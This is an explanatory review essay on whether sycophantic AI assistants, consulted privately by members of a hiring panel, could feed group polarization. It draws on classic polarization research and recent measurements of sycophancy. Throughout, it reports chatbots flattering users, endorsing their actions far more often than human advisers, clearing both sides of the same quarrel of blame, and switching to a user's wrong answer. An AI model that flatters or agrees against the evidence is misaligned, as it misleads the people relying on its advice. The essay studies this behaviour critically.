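# Sycophantic AI assistants and group polarization in human deliberation

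## Sycophancy, group polarization and how one could feed the other

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence warrants. Group polarization occurs when people discuss a question and their average view moves further in the direction they already favoured. Social psychologists were studying it decades before AI assistants were available. The two may now be connected, because many people consult an assistant about a question before discussing it with their colleagues.

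Suppose a five-person hiring panel has interviewed a candidate and will decide the next morning. That evening, each member goes home, describes the interview to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and asks what to make of it. One writes that the candidate was brilliant and a little abrasive, which surely doesn't matter in this job. Another writes that she was abrasive and asks whether it is fair to hold that against her. If the assistants answer each person in line with the view their question suggests, all five will arrive better prepared and more confident, without knowing what the others read. This might change how the meeting goes, but it is much less obvious in which direction.

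### How sycophantic the assistants are

Early tests of sycophancy counted how often a model agreed with claims that anyone can check, such as "Nice is the capital of France". A hiring decision can't be checked this way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues therefore measured what they call social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. An assistant can be sycophantic in this sense while contradicting its user, because someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" usually hopes to hear the opposite.

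Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. They report that, across 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as lying about having sent documents, and the models endorsed 47% of these actions.

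The summary figure that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts in their preprint of the same title. Among advice replies that took a side, human advisers endorsed the asker's action 39.1% of the time, while the models did so 77% to 94% of the time, or about 87% on average. The models therefore endorsed the action more than twice as often, a gap of 48 points. The 49 appears to be the average of gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points, though the paper doesn't state this.

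Cheng and colleagues' main rate counts only replies that took a side, for both the models and the human advisers. It leaves out the 57% to 86% of each model's advice replies that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication. Across all replies, GPT-5 openly endorsed the user's action about 39% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 18% and the human advisers about 12%. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, were at roughly the human level. So a panel member who asks for advice will often get a noncommittal reply, but when the assistant does take a side, it is nearly always the user's.

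Those 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Measurements of newer models suggest that they are still sycophantic, at rates that vary by model and by how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four later models on the Reddit conflicts, both through the consumer website and through the API, the developers' channel that most researchers use. They counted how often each model validated the user, softened criticism, accepted the user's framing, and cleared both parties to the same quarrel of blame. Pooled over the four behaviours, the rate for ChatGPT-5.3 was 81.6% on the website and 63.6% through the API. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 63.8% against 45.4%, and for Gemini 3 Flash 57.4% against 47.1%. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a lower rate on the website, at 60.5% against 68.3%. People on hiring panels use the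 website, so API tests may well understate the sycophancy that most of them encounter.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models switched to the answer a user suggested on questions with right answers. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Anthropic released these models in June and July 2026, according to the release list in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Anthropic's own assessment of Sonnet 5 describes its sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which was already the least sycophantic of the ten models Yu and Rau (2026) compared in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. These results can all be true because giving in on a factual question and taking someone's side in a quarrel are different behaviours, and a model can be good at resisting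 only one of them.

Some of what the social tests measure as sycophancy may also just be good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers reworded human comments from the same Reddit forum to sound more receptive while keeping their conclusions, and measured sycophancy still rose. The Reddit material is also mostly about families, flatmates and partners. Yu and Rau studied 20 real conflicts, half of them from workplaces, and found less sycophancy in the work conflicts than in the personal ones. The hiring panel is therefore probably a milder case than the headline figures suggest.

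### Why they agree so much

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like it. Developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement, whether or not anyone intended it to. People do seem to have this preference. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of them, though the comparison included no neutral reply. Yu and Rau showed about a thousand people replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust peaked around the neutral and mildly supportive levels, then fell once the flattery became obvious. People therefore seem to prefer agreement that still sounds balanced,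 which is also the kind they are least likely to notice.

It is not clear that ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three openly documented model families after each stage of training. The models first learned to imitate example answers and were then trained on preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, these are small models built on public data, and a commercial assistant tuned on feedback from its own users could behave differently.

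Shapira and colleagues found that the models they tested gave in to a user's wrong answer about as often even when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the reply. A wrong answer attributed to an expert or a textbook swayed the models more than the user's own opinion did. On this account, the problem is partly that models give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. The practical result for the panel is similar under either explanation, because each member writes their own prompt and will probably include their leaning (the direction they favour before taking advice or discussing).

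### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

"The group got more extreme" can mean several things, and an assistant could cause one of them without the others. The invented scores below show each panel member's view on a scale from −5 (certainly reject) to +5 (certainly hire).

| Panel | Before | After | Average | Distance from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, polarizes | +1, +1, +2, +3, +3 | +3, +3, +3, +4, +4 | +2.0 → +3.4 | 2 → 1 |
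| Mixed, bipolarizes | −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | −4, −3, 0, +3, +4 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 8 |
| Mixed, converges | −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | −1, 0, 0, 0, +1 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 |

A like-minded group is one whose members all lean the same way before discussion. The like-minded panel in the table shows group polarization because its average moves further towards hiring, from +2.0 to +3.4, even though its members end up closer together than they began. Anyone who measured only disagreement would conclude that discussion had made the panel more moderate. All five members would have hired the candidate anyway, so the vote doesn't change, but they may no longer bother to call her references.

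A mixed group has members on both sides. In the second row the two camps move apart, which is called bipolarization, and in the third row they converge. The average stays at exactly zero in both cases. The average is therefore a useful measure of change in a like-minded group but nearly useless in an evenly split one, where the gap between the camps shows whether they have moved apart or closer together.

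Bipolarization can also appear in a population when no single group shows it. For example, a second panel in another department, the mirror image of the first, might start at −2.0 and end at −3.4. The members of each panel would have moved closer together, while the gap between the panels would have grown from 4 points to 6.8.

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group suppresses doubt and dissent to keep agreement. It concerns what people say, and their private opinions need not change. Suppose the five members' private views of the candidate are +4, +3, +2, −1 and −2, but the two doubters see that the group is leaning towards approval and call the candidate "fine". The minutes will record a unanimous decision, although a secret ballot would have gone three to two.

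People show false consensus when they overestimate how many others share their view. On a panel split three to two in favour, each of the two opponents might believe that three of their four colleagues have the same doubts, when only one does. This is an error in a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe or choose, and it can be large even in a person whose own position is quite moderate.

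### Private and shared assistants

Each panel member in the example used a private assistant, which one member consults without the rest of the group seeing the exchange. A shared assistant takes part in the group's discussion, and everyone reads its replies.

When people consult assistants privately, the same model can agree with both sides. Klem and Peters made the closest measurement of this. They gave a model both parties' accounts of each quarrel separately and counted how often it cleared both of blame. DeepSeek did so in 43% of quarrels on its website and 82.3% through the API. Two panel members who disagree about the abrasive candidate are in much the same position, and if the model agreed with both, neither would find out unless they compared transcripts.

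A shared assistant can't do this so easily, because everyone would see the contradiction. It could still side with whoever typed the question or with the majority, or praise both camps without taking a position. Siding with the majority would put pressure on the minority that a private assistant doesn't. Most research on sycophancy studies one person alone with a chatbot, so its results may not apply to a group sharing an assistant.

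### The route from one member to the group

Private assistants can change what the panel does only by first changing something in its members, and the simplest candidate is their positions. If each assistant moves its user one point further in the direction they already lean, the like-minded panel starts its discussion at +2, +2, +3, +4, +4, an average of +3.0 instead of +2.0. The mixed panel starts at −3, −2, 0, +2, +3. The same assistant behaviour has prepared the like-minded panel for polarization and the mixed panel for bipolarization.

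Neither panel has polarized in the strict sense yet, because its members have not held their discussion. The discussion might amplify the shift, leave it unchanged or undo it. A researcher who first asked for opinions at the start of the meeting would mistake views the assistant had already shifted for the members' original ones, and could miss a large effect of AI.

A member's confidence can change even if her position doesn't. She may have been unsure at +2 and arrive at the discussion still at +2 but certain. She will probably speak earlier and give way less, and colleagues may take her certainty as a sign of knowledge.

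An assistant can enlarge the argument pool, the set of all arguments on a question that members could bring to the discussion, by raising points that nobody on the panel had thought of. It can also make the pool look larger than it is. If four members ask the same model and get the same two points in the candidate's favour, those points will come up four times in the meeting and sound like four independent judgments. The problem is worst in what psychologists call a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each holds alone. For example, one member may have heard from a former colleague that the candidate walked out of her last two projects. If his assistant tells him that such gossip is best ignored, he may never mention it to the panel.

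A sycophantic assistant could also change what panel members believe about their colleagues' views. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the model instructed to take the user's side raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. After a conversation like that, a panel member has had little reason to wonder what her colleagues think and may assume that they agree with her.

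Any step in this chain can fail. The shift may fade overnight, or colleagues may give little weight to hearing that ChatGPT agreed. On a mixed panel, opponents with well-prepared arguments may correct each other's errors. A sycophantic assistant also affirms sceptics as readily as supporters. On a panel of four supporters and one sceptic, it makes all five more confident, and the sceptic, who might otherwise have kept quiet, may change their behaviour most.

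## How discussion makes groups more extreme

Even without AI assistants, discussion often pushes group members further towards the view most of them already held. Any effect assistants have on the hiring panel is added to this one. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the push, and these lead to different predictions about what happens when members are already sure they are right before the discussion starts.

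### From the risky shift to group polarization

Around 1960, most people expected a committee to be more cautious than its members, because compromise would cancel out the bolder opinions. James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, tested this in 1961 with male graduate students of industrial management. They read twelve dilemmas, each a choice between a safe option and a risky one that might turn out better. In one, a man with a secure job for life gets an offer from a new company with an uncertain future. The students gave the lowest probability of the company proving sound at which they would tell him to accept, so 3 in 10 was a bolder answer than 7 in 10.

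The students answered alone, then agreed on a unanimous answer in a group, then answered alone again, knowing they were free to differ from the group. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that twelve of the thirteen groups shifted towards greater risk. Of the private answers afterwards, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution and 45% had not changed. So discussion changed some students' own opinions as well as the answers they would agree to in a group.

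Other researchers soon found the same "risky shift" in groups of men and in groups of women. But on a few dilemmas, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain, discussion reliably made groups more cautious. A second look at Stoner's data suggested why. Groups had shifted most towards risk on dilemmas where members favoured risk before discussion, and had hardly shifted where members started near the middle of the scale.

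In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect didn't depend on risk. They had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom the students tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike. Both attitudes became stronger. Moscovici and Zavalloni called this group polarization. A year later David Myers and George Bishop had people discuss racial issues with others of similar attitudes, and the gap between the more and the less prejudiced groups grew. Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed such experiments in 1976 and concluded that discussion strengthens whatever leaning a group starts with.

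Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that more than 200 studies had by then found polarization in groups whose members all began with the same inclination. People tend to omit this condition when they retell the finding, which does not cover panels split into two camps.

### Persuasive arguments and social comparison

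Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur thought that people polarize because they hear new arguments. On a panel that leans toward hiring a candidate, each member knows some of the reasons to hire and perhaps one or two reasons not to, and these differ a little from person to person. Members mostly mention the reasons that support their own leaning, so nearly everything they say favours hiring. By the end, each of them knows more reasons in favour than before, and hardly any more against. This can happen even if nobody is biased or eager to please, because an open-minded person would also move after hearing five good new arguments on one side and none on the other.

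If this explanation is right, people should shift when they get the arguments without learning where anyone stands. People did shift this way in experiments that Burnstein and Vinokur ran in 1973 and 1974. Other researchers found that the number of arguments and the side they favoured predicted the size of a group's shift fairly well.

Mock juries show that arguments can matter more than jurors' initial views. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied over 500 juries with more than 3,000 members, and found that juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured before discussion. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue for a larger award than a smaller one. When jurors rated how severe a punishment should be on a scale with fixed ends, they polarized in the ordinary way, with severe juries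 becoming more severe and lenient ones more lenient.

The main rival explanation is social comparison, which concerns how people want to appear to themselves and others. For example, a panel member at +2 may think she has a better eye for talent than most of her colleagues and assume that they are less enthusiastic about the candidate than she is. If two of them turn out to be at +3, she has to move to +4 to still stand out as the one who spots talent. If several members do this, the average rises, though nobody has learned anything about the candidate. This differs from ordinary conformity, because someone who only wanted to fit in would move to the average and stop there.

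The natural test is to show people each other's positions without letting them talk. In a 1967 experiment by Teger and Pruitt, cited by Sunstein, people who did this shifted about half as much as they would have with a discussion. Sunstein also points out that this doesn't settle much, because if four sensible colleagues all rate a candidate at +3, that is some evidence that she is good, and a member who then raises their own rating may only be trying to get the answer right.

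Both theories make the same prediction about like-minded groups, so for years most experiments couldn't separate them. Vinokur and Burnstein tested them against each other in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, a pair of experiments with 455 undergraduates, using groups made up of two camps of similar size on opposite sides of a question. On their reading of social comparison, the camps should move apart, because each member tries to be a good example of their own side. Persuasive arguments should bring the camps together, because each has reasons the other hasn't heard. The camps moved a long way towards each other, and there was only a little ordinary polarization by comparison. They converged less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard the other side's arguments.

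Burnstein and Vinokur maintained in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, their 1977 reply to their critics Sanders and Baron, that arguments alone were enough to explain polarization. Sanders and Baron thought that social comparison motivated people to shift their positions and that arguments made the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations. The average correlation with the size of the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These averages come from different sets of experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which process is stronger. Still, most psychologists have since accepted that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

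### Rival groups, agreement and repetition

John Turner and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s that polarization is a form of conformity. In their self-categorization theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group move towards what they take to be its typical position. This is the position that best sets the group apart from outsiders while staying close to insiders, so it need not be the group's average. Turner expressed this as the ratio of a position's average distance from outsiders to its average distance from other members.

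Suppose the members of the like-minded panel, at +1, +1, +2, +3 and +3, know that a rival department rates the candidate at −1. The ratio is 1.6 for a member at +1 (a distance of 2 from the rivals, divided by an average distance of 1.25 from the other members), 3.0 for the member at +2 and 3.2 for a member at +3. The enthusiasts are therefore the most typical members, and the others move towards them. If the rivals were at +5 instead, the figures would be reversed and the panel would move down towards +1. Hogg, Turner and Davidson reported this sort of pattern in 1990. Groups that faced a riskier rival group became more cautious, groups that faced a more cautious one became riskier, and groups in between settled on their own average. The theory is less useful for the many panels that have no rival in mind.

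A simpler explanation is that agreement makes people more confident, and confident people take stronger positions. Someone who isn't sure about a candidate may stay near the middle to avoid being badly wrong. If she learns that a colleague agrees with her, she has less reason to hedge. Robert Baron and his colleagues called this social corroboration in 1996, and reported that people became more extreme after learning that others shared their opinion. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists corroboration alongside information and social comparison as a cause of polarization. A bare "I agree" would be enough for corroboration, which doesn't depend on new reasons, as persuasive arguments do, or on a wish to be ahead of the others, as social comparison does.

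These explanations are all about what people hear from others. Brauer and colleagues suspected that hearing oneself state a view several times was also part of the cause. An ordinary discussion can't show this, because people hear most about the topics they talk about most. So they put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political questions, and had them meet in pairs 15 times, for one minute each. In each meeting, each student got a slip of paper with the question to talk about. One student might state his view on health care six times and hear about it twice, while another might never mention it but hear about it three times.

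Students gave more extreme answers afterwards to the questions their groups had discussed than to the ones they hadn't, at 5.81 against 4.84 points from neutral on a scale with a maximum of 14. Each extra time a student stated a view added about 0.09 points. Students stated each view 2.6 times on average, so this would account for roughly a quarter of the difference. Hearing a view more often had no reliable effect, but hearing it from one more person added 0.21 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Hearing a point once from each of three colleagues may therefore polarize someone more than hearing it three times from one colleague.

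In recordings of 16 of the groups, Brauer and colleagues unexpectedly found that stating a view had the strongest effect in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. The correlation was highest, at 0.57, when the listener later repeated the speaker's argument back. In a second experiment, with groups of three talking more freely, they gave one member of each group secret instructions. In half the groups, this person was to reuse the others' arguments as much as possible, with remarks like "as Jennifer pointed out", and in the other half to avoid doing so. Each statement of a view added 0.44 points in the groups where this person was told to reuse arguments and 0.14 in the others.

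This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. The difference was statistically significant at the usual level only after Brauer and colleagues left out one group that had almost nothing to say about any of the topics. The two kinds of group differed in how closely a person's shift tracked the number of times they had spoken, but not reliably in how much they polarized overall. Brauer and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument, but they hadn't tested this against other possibilities, such as the argument becoming easier to remember.

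In the same experiment, the average distance from neutral rose from 8.36 to 8.85 points out of 14 after 16 minutes of discussion. On the hiring panel's scale from −5 to +5, that would be a shift of less than 0.2. The like-minded panel in the earlier table moved by 1.4, which makes the pattern easy to see but is far more than the shift in this experiment.

### Boulder, Colorado Springs and the "law"

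Sunstein, a legal scholar, thought that lawyers and political theorists had almost entirely overlooked group polarization. They tended to assume that discussion improves decisions by bringing out competing views, and he wanted them to consider groups with few competing views. His "law of group polarization" applies Myers and Lamm's rule to juries, legislatures, panels of judges and online discussion groups. One of his examples is a group moderately inclined to hire a job candidate, which he expects to support her "with considerable enthusiasm" after talking it over. He describes the law as a statistical regularity and notes that a group can move the other way if those who disagree are especially convincing.

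In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested whether discussion also makes ordinary citizens more extreme on live political questions. They had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group consisted only of people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or only of people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Opinions within each group became more alike. On all three questions, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities moved apart, as the two panels did in the earlier example.

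In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report that the members' anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme and more uniform, so the shift wasn't limited to what people would say aloud. The experiment was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, but it shows that the laboratory effect can appear among adults talking about things they care about.

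### Discussions that don't polarize

The best-known exception is the deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers draw a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, and randomly assign them to small moderated groups. The groups also put questions to a panel of experts. Participants fill in an anonymous questionnaire before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a decision.

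Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analyzed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group separately on each issue gave them 2,601 cases. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored each case by how far the group's average moved, with a positive score if it moved towards the end the group was already nearer to. A group that went from 0.60 to 0.65 would score +0.05, and so would one that went from 0.40 to 0.35. If discussion routinely polarized these groups, most scores would have been positive. Only 45.4% were, and the average was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle. People didn't ignore the discussion, since individual opinions changed by 0.203 on average, in one direction or the other.

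Fishkin co-wrote the paper, so he has an interest in the method looking good. The finding doesn't really contradict the older experiments, because random assignment produces groups with a range of opinions, and the classic effect needs members who lean the same way. Sunstein had noticed in 1999 that Fishkin's groups didn't polarize systematically. He credited the briefing material, which added arguments beyond those the participants brought.

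*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) is a harder test because it kept the briefing and the moderators but removed the disagreement from some groups. An enclave is a like-minded group. The researchers surveyed people around Turku in Finland about immigration, left out those near the middle, and brought 207 of the rest together for a day. Some joined groups of about eight who all leaned the same way, and others joined groups with four people from each side. Everyone heard a short factual briefing. A moderator read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other points of view, and the groups then talked for most of four hours. The surveys measured opinion on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). A control group only filled in the surveys.

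| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change in control group, same leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| Against, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +0.50 |
| In favour, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | −0.51 |
| In favour, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | −0.51 |

The like-minded opponents of immigration became more favourable to it, the opposite of what the law of group polarization predicts. Grönlund and colleagues concluded that deliberative rules curb polarization. But people in their control group drifted towards the middle without discussing anything, perhaps because the surveys had made them think. Researchers can also expect some drift whenever they pick people for having strong scores, since a few of those scores will have been flukes. Relative to that drift, the like-minded opponents moderated by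 less than 0.2 points, while the like-minded supporters became more extreme by 0.8.

There was polarization in this experiment, on one side. Compared with the control group, all four sets of participants moved in favour of immigration. Something about the day seems to have caused this, perhaps the briefing, the emphasis on respect, or better arguments on that side. The comparison is rough, because the control group started from somewhat different positions and the opponents who turned up were milder than those who stayed away. But the experiment is still weaker evidence that rules prevent polarization than its headline result suggests. Personal characteristics don't explain much either. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same experiment in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* and found that the people who became more extreme had much the same social,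 cognitive and emotional profiles as those who became more moderate.

In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund examine whether deliberative norms can limit polarization in groups that already agree. In a Finnish experiment on this question, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in like-minded groups. Groups that talked without rules or a facilitator tended to polarize, while having both reduced the effect. Since all the groups were like-minded, their make-up can't explain the difference.

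*Deliberation and Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which even like-minded groups became more moderate when real money was at stake. The 216 participants divided sums between themselves and a local refugee organisation, first alone, then in groups, then alone again. Discussion moved the groups towards a fair split whether or not their members had started out alike, and whether they needed unanimity or just took the median. The most selfish members of mixed groups gave up the most. The effect disappeared when people decided alone again. In Colorado, by contrast, people's anonymous opinions had shifted too. Dividing money may be a special case, because nearly everyone knows what a fair split looks like and would be embarrassed to argue against it in front of others. Hiring decisions and affirmative action have no such obvious midpoint.

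These studies suggest that like-minded people polarize when they supply all the arguments themselves and nobody manages the conversation. Luskin and colleagues add that deliberative polls don't ask for a joint decision, and that moderators discourage people from announcing which option they prefer. Both features should weaken social comparison, though few researchers have tested them separately. The hiring panel has none of these protections. It must reach a decision, its members will probably open by giving their verdicts, and no outsider has prepared a balanced summary of the candidate's record. An even-handed assistant might supply something like that summary, but a sycophantic one would give each member a different briefing, slanted towards that member's existing view.

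### If every member arrives already affirmed

The explanations were hard to distinguish in the early experiments because they mostly predicted the same shift. They predict different shifts when each member of a like-minded group has spent the previous evening talking to an assistant that agreed with them.

| Explanation | Prediction if every member arrives already affirmed |
|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | Discussion pushes the group further only if the assistants gave members different arguments, since people who have all read the same points have little left to tell each other. |
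| Social comparison | Members shift again when they hear each other's positions, unless they had already assumed that their colleagues were just as enthusiastic. |
| Self-categorization | The group ends up further out by roughly as much as the assistants had already moved its members, with an extra push only if it has a rival group in mind. |
| Corroboration | Most of the shift happens before the meeting, provided that an assistant's agreement reassures people as a colleague's would. |
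| Repeated expression | Members arrive more extreme even if the assistant told them nothing new, because they have already put their view into words and read it back with approval. |

If corroboration or repeated expression makes opinions more extreme, much of the shift should happen the evening before the meeting, when people consult an assistant. Under social comparison, opinions could still shift considerably during the meeting. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to ask for opinions before anyone consults an assistant, just before the discussion, and after it.

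According to persuasive arguments theory, Vinokur and Burnstein's two camps converged because each had reasons the other hadn't heard. If sycophantic assistants give both camps in a mixed group more reasons of that kind, discussion should bring them closer together than it otherwise would, as long as the members are still willing to listen.

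## What a sycophantic assistant does to a member's position

In the hiring example, each member's assistant moved them one point further in the direction they already leaned. Real assistants seem to move people much less, and experiments have found shifts in both directions. People who talked about politics with a flattering chatbot ended up with slightly more extreme attitudes. People who took advice from an ordinary chatbot before making a decision ended up closer to those who had leaned the other way, even though most of its arguments supported their own side. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the flattering chatbots had instructions to flatter.

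### Chatbots with instructions to agree

The best evidence that sycophancy makes positions more extreme comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), in which Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control, had a short conversation with GPT-4o and then rated their support again. GPT-4o had instructions to validate people's views in one group, instructions to question them in a second, and no instructions in a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

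Attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after a conversation with the sycophantic chatbot and 2.28 points less extreme after one with the disagreeable chatbot, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). On the hiring panel's scale from −5 to +5, the rise would be about a quarter of a point at most. People also became more certain of their views. They thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, but the disagreeable one still made them more moderate.

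Rathje and colleagues expected the chatbot without instructions to make people more extreme too, but it did not do so significantly. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model wasn't sycophantic. Alternatively, the model may have agreed with people while also telling them things that weighed against their positions, as happened in a later experiment on decisions.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots built on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested whether the effects of sycophancy come from one-sided facts or from validation. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts supporting the user's view, and others only validated it. The disagreeable chatbots likewise either gave facts or only disagreed. People who got facts ended up more extreme with the sycophantic chatbot than with the disagreeable one, but there was no such difference among people who got no facts. Rathje and colleagues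 conclude that one-sided facts make people more extreme, while validation makes the conversation more enjoyable.

This is a good test, but it compares the two kinds of chatbot with each other, so some of the difference may come from the disagreeable chatbot's facts making people more moderate. The groups also had at most about 300 people each, which is small for detecting an effect of two or three points, so the experiment may have missed a small effect of validation alone. Still, the result counts against the idea that a bare "I agree" from a chatbot makes people more extreme, as a colleague's agreement might, and fits better with the persuasive arguments theory.

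A chatbot that argues back may not make everyone more moderate. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports on 336 people who talked with chatbots instructed to persuade them. An exploratory reading of the transcripts suggested that people with moderate views were easier to convince, and that some people with extreme views may have held their views more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. However, the larger experiments found that disagreement made people more moderate on average.

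### Ordinary advice on thirty decisions

A panel member who consults ChatGPT before a meeting probably hasn't told it to agree with her. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested something closer to her situation in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They took 30 decision tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't choose tasks that suited a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and deciding whether to support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. In 24 of the 30 tasks, people's choices could affect what they earned.

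In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each did ten of these tasks. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. They were then randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the control condition, they went straight to their decision. In the baseline condition, they first talked to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT. In the "more sycophantic" condition, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Half the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. The conversations lasted about three minutes and began with a ready-made message that included the person's leaning, which 86% of people sent unedited.

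To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the options, and had another language model mark which of them the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. (The model agreed with human raters 79% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.) In the baseline condition, 62% of the considerations supported the user's leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if the consideration favoured the user's side. In all 30 tasks, it also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

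Even so, the baseline chatbot brought people closer together. In the control condition, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary.) After a conversation with the baseline chatbot, they were about 0.81 apart. The gap had shrunk by roughly a fifth, and the two sides had moved towards each other by almost equal amounts.

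One of the tasks shows how this can happen. Three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund, which is multiplied by 1.2 and split equally between them. One participant who was leaning towards contributing little talked to the baseline chatbot. It said that holding back was tempting, but it also suggested contributing 40 to 50% and worked out what the group would gain if everyone contributed. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which called their past disappointments a valuable guide and encouraged them to trust their instincts. They put in nothing. Two conversations prove little, but they illustrate the difference between a chatbot that mostly agrees and one that does almost nothing but agree.

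Although 38% of the baseline chatbot's considerations did not support the user, people may not experience this as disagreement. In the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants were worse at recognising a political chatbot's stance when it disagreed with them, perhaps because it did so respectfully.

Surprisingly, advice slanted towards people's own side moves them away from it. Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred explanation, which they set out in a formal model, is that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it. If a friend who always agrees with you offers three reasons for your plan and two against it, you might reasonably conclude that the plan has problems. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing arguments count for more because people have already thought of the arguments for their own side. They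 also found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept.

Other results support the idea that people were learning. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on these the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. They didn't converge more when people chatted for longer or the chatbot asked more questions, as they might have if people had only needed time to think. These patterns in convergence are correlations within the baseline conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with the control condition.

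The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten of those. The only widening that was at least marginally significant came in a task where people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. One such result in 30 is no more than chance would produce. Conlon and Schwardmann found no kind of task in which the chatbot widened the gap, and no significant difference between moral and other tasks. But the estimated convergence in the moral tasks was only 0.07, and it was uncertain enough that a small divergence is also possible.

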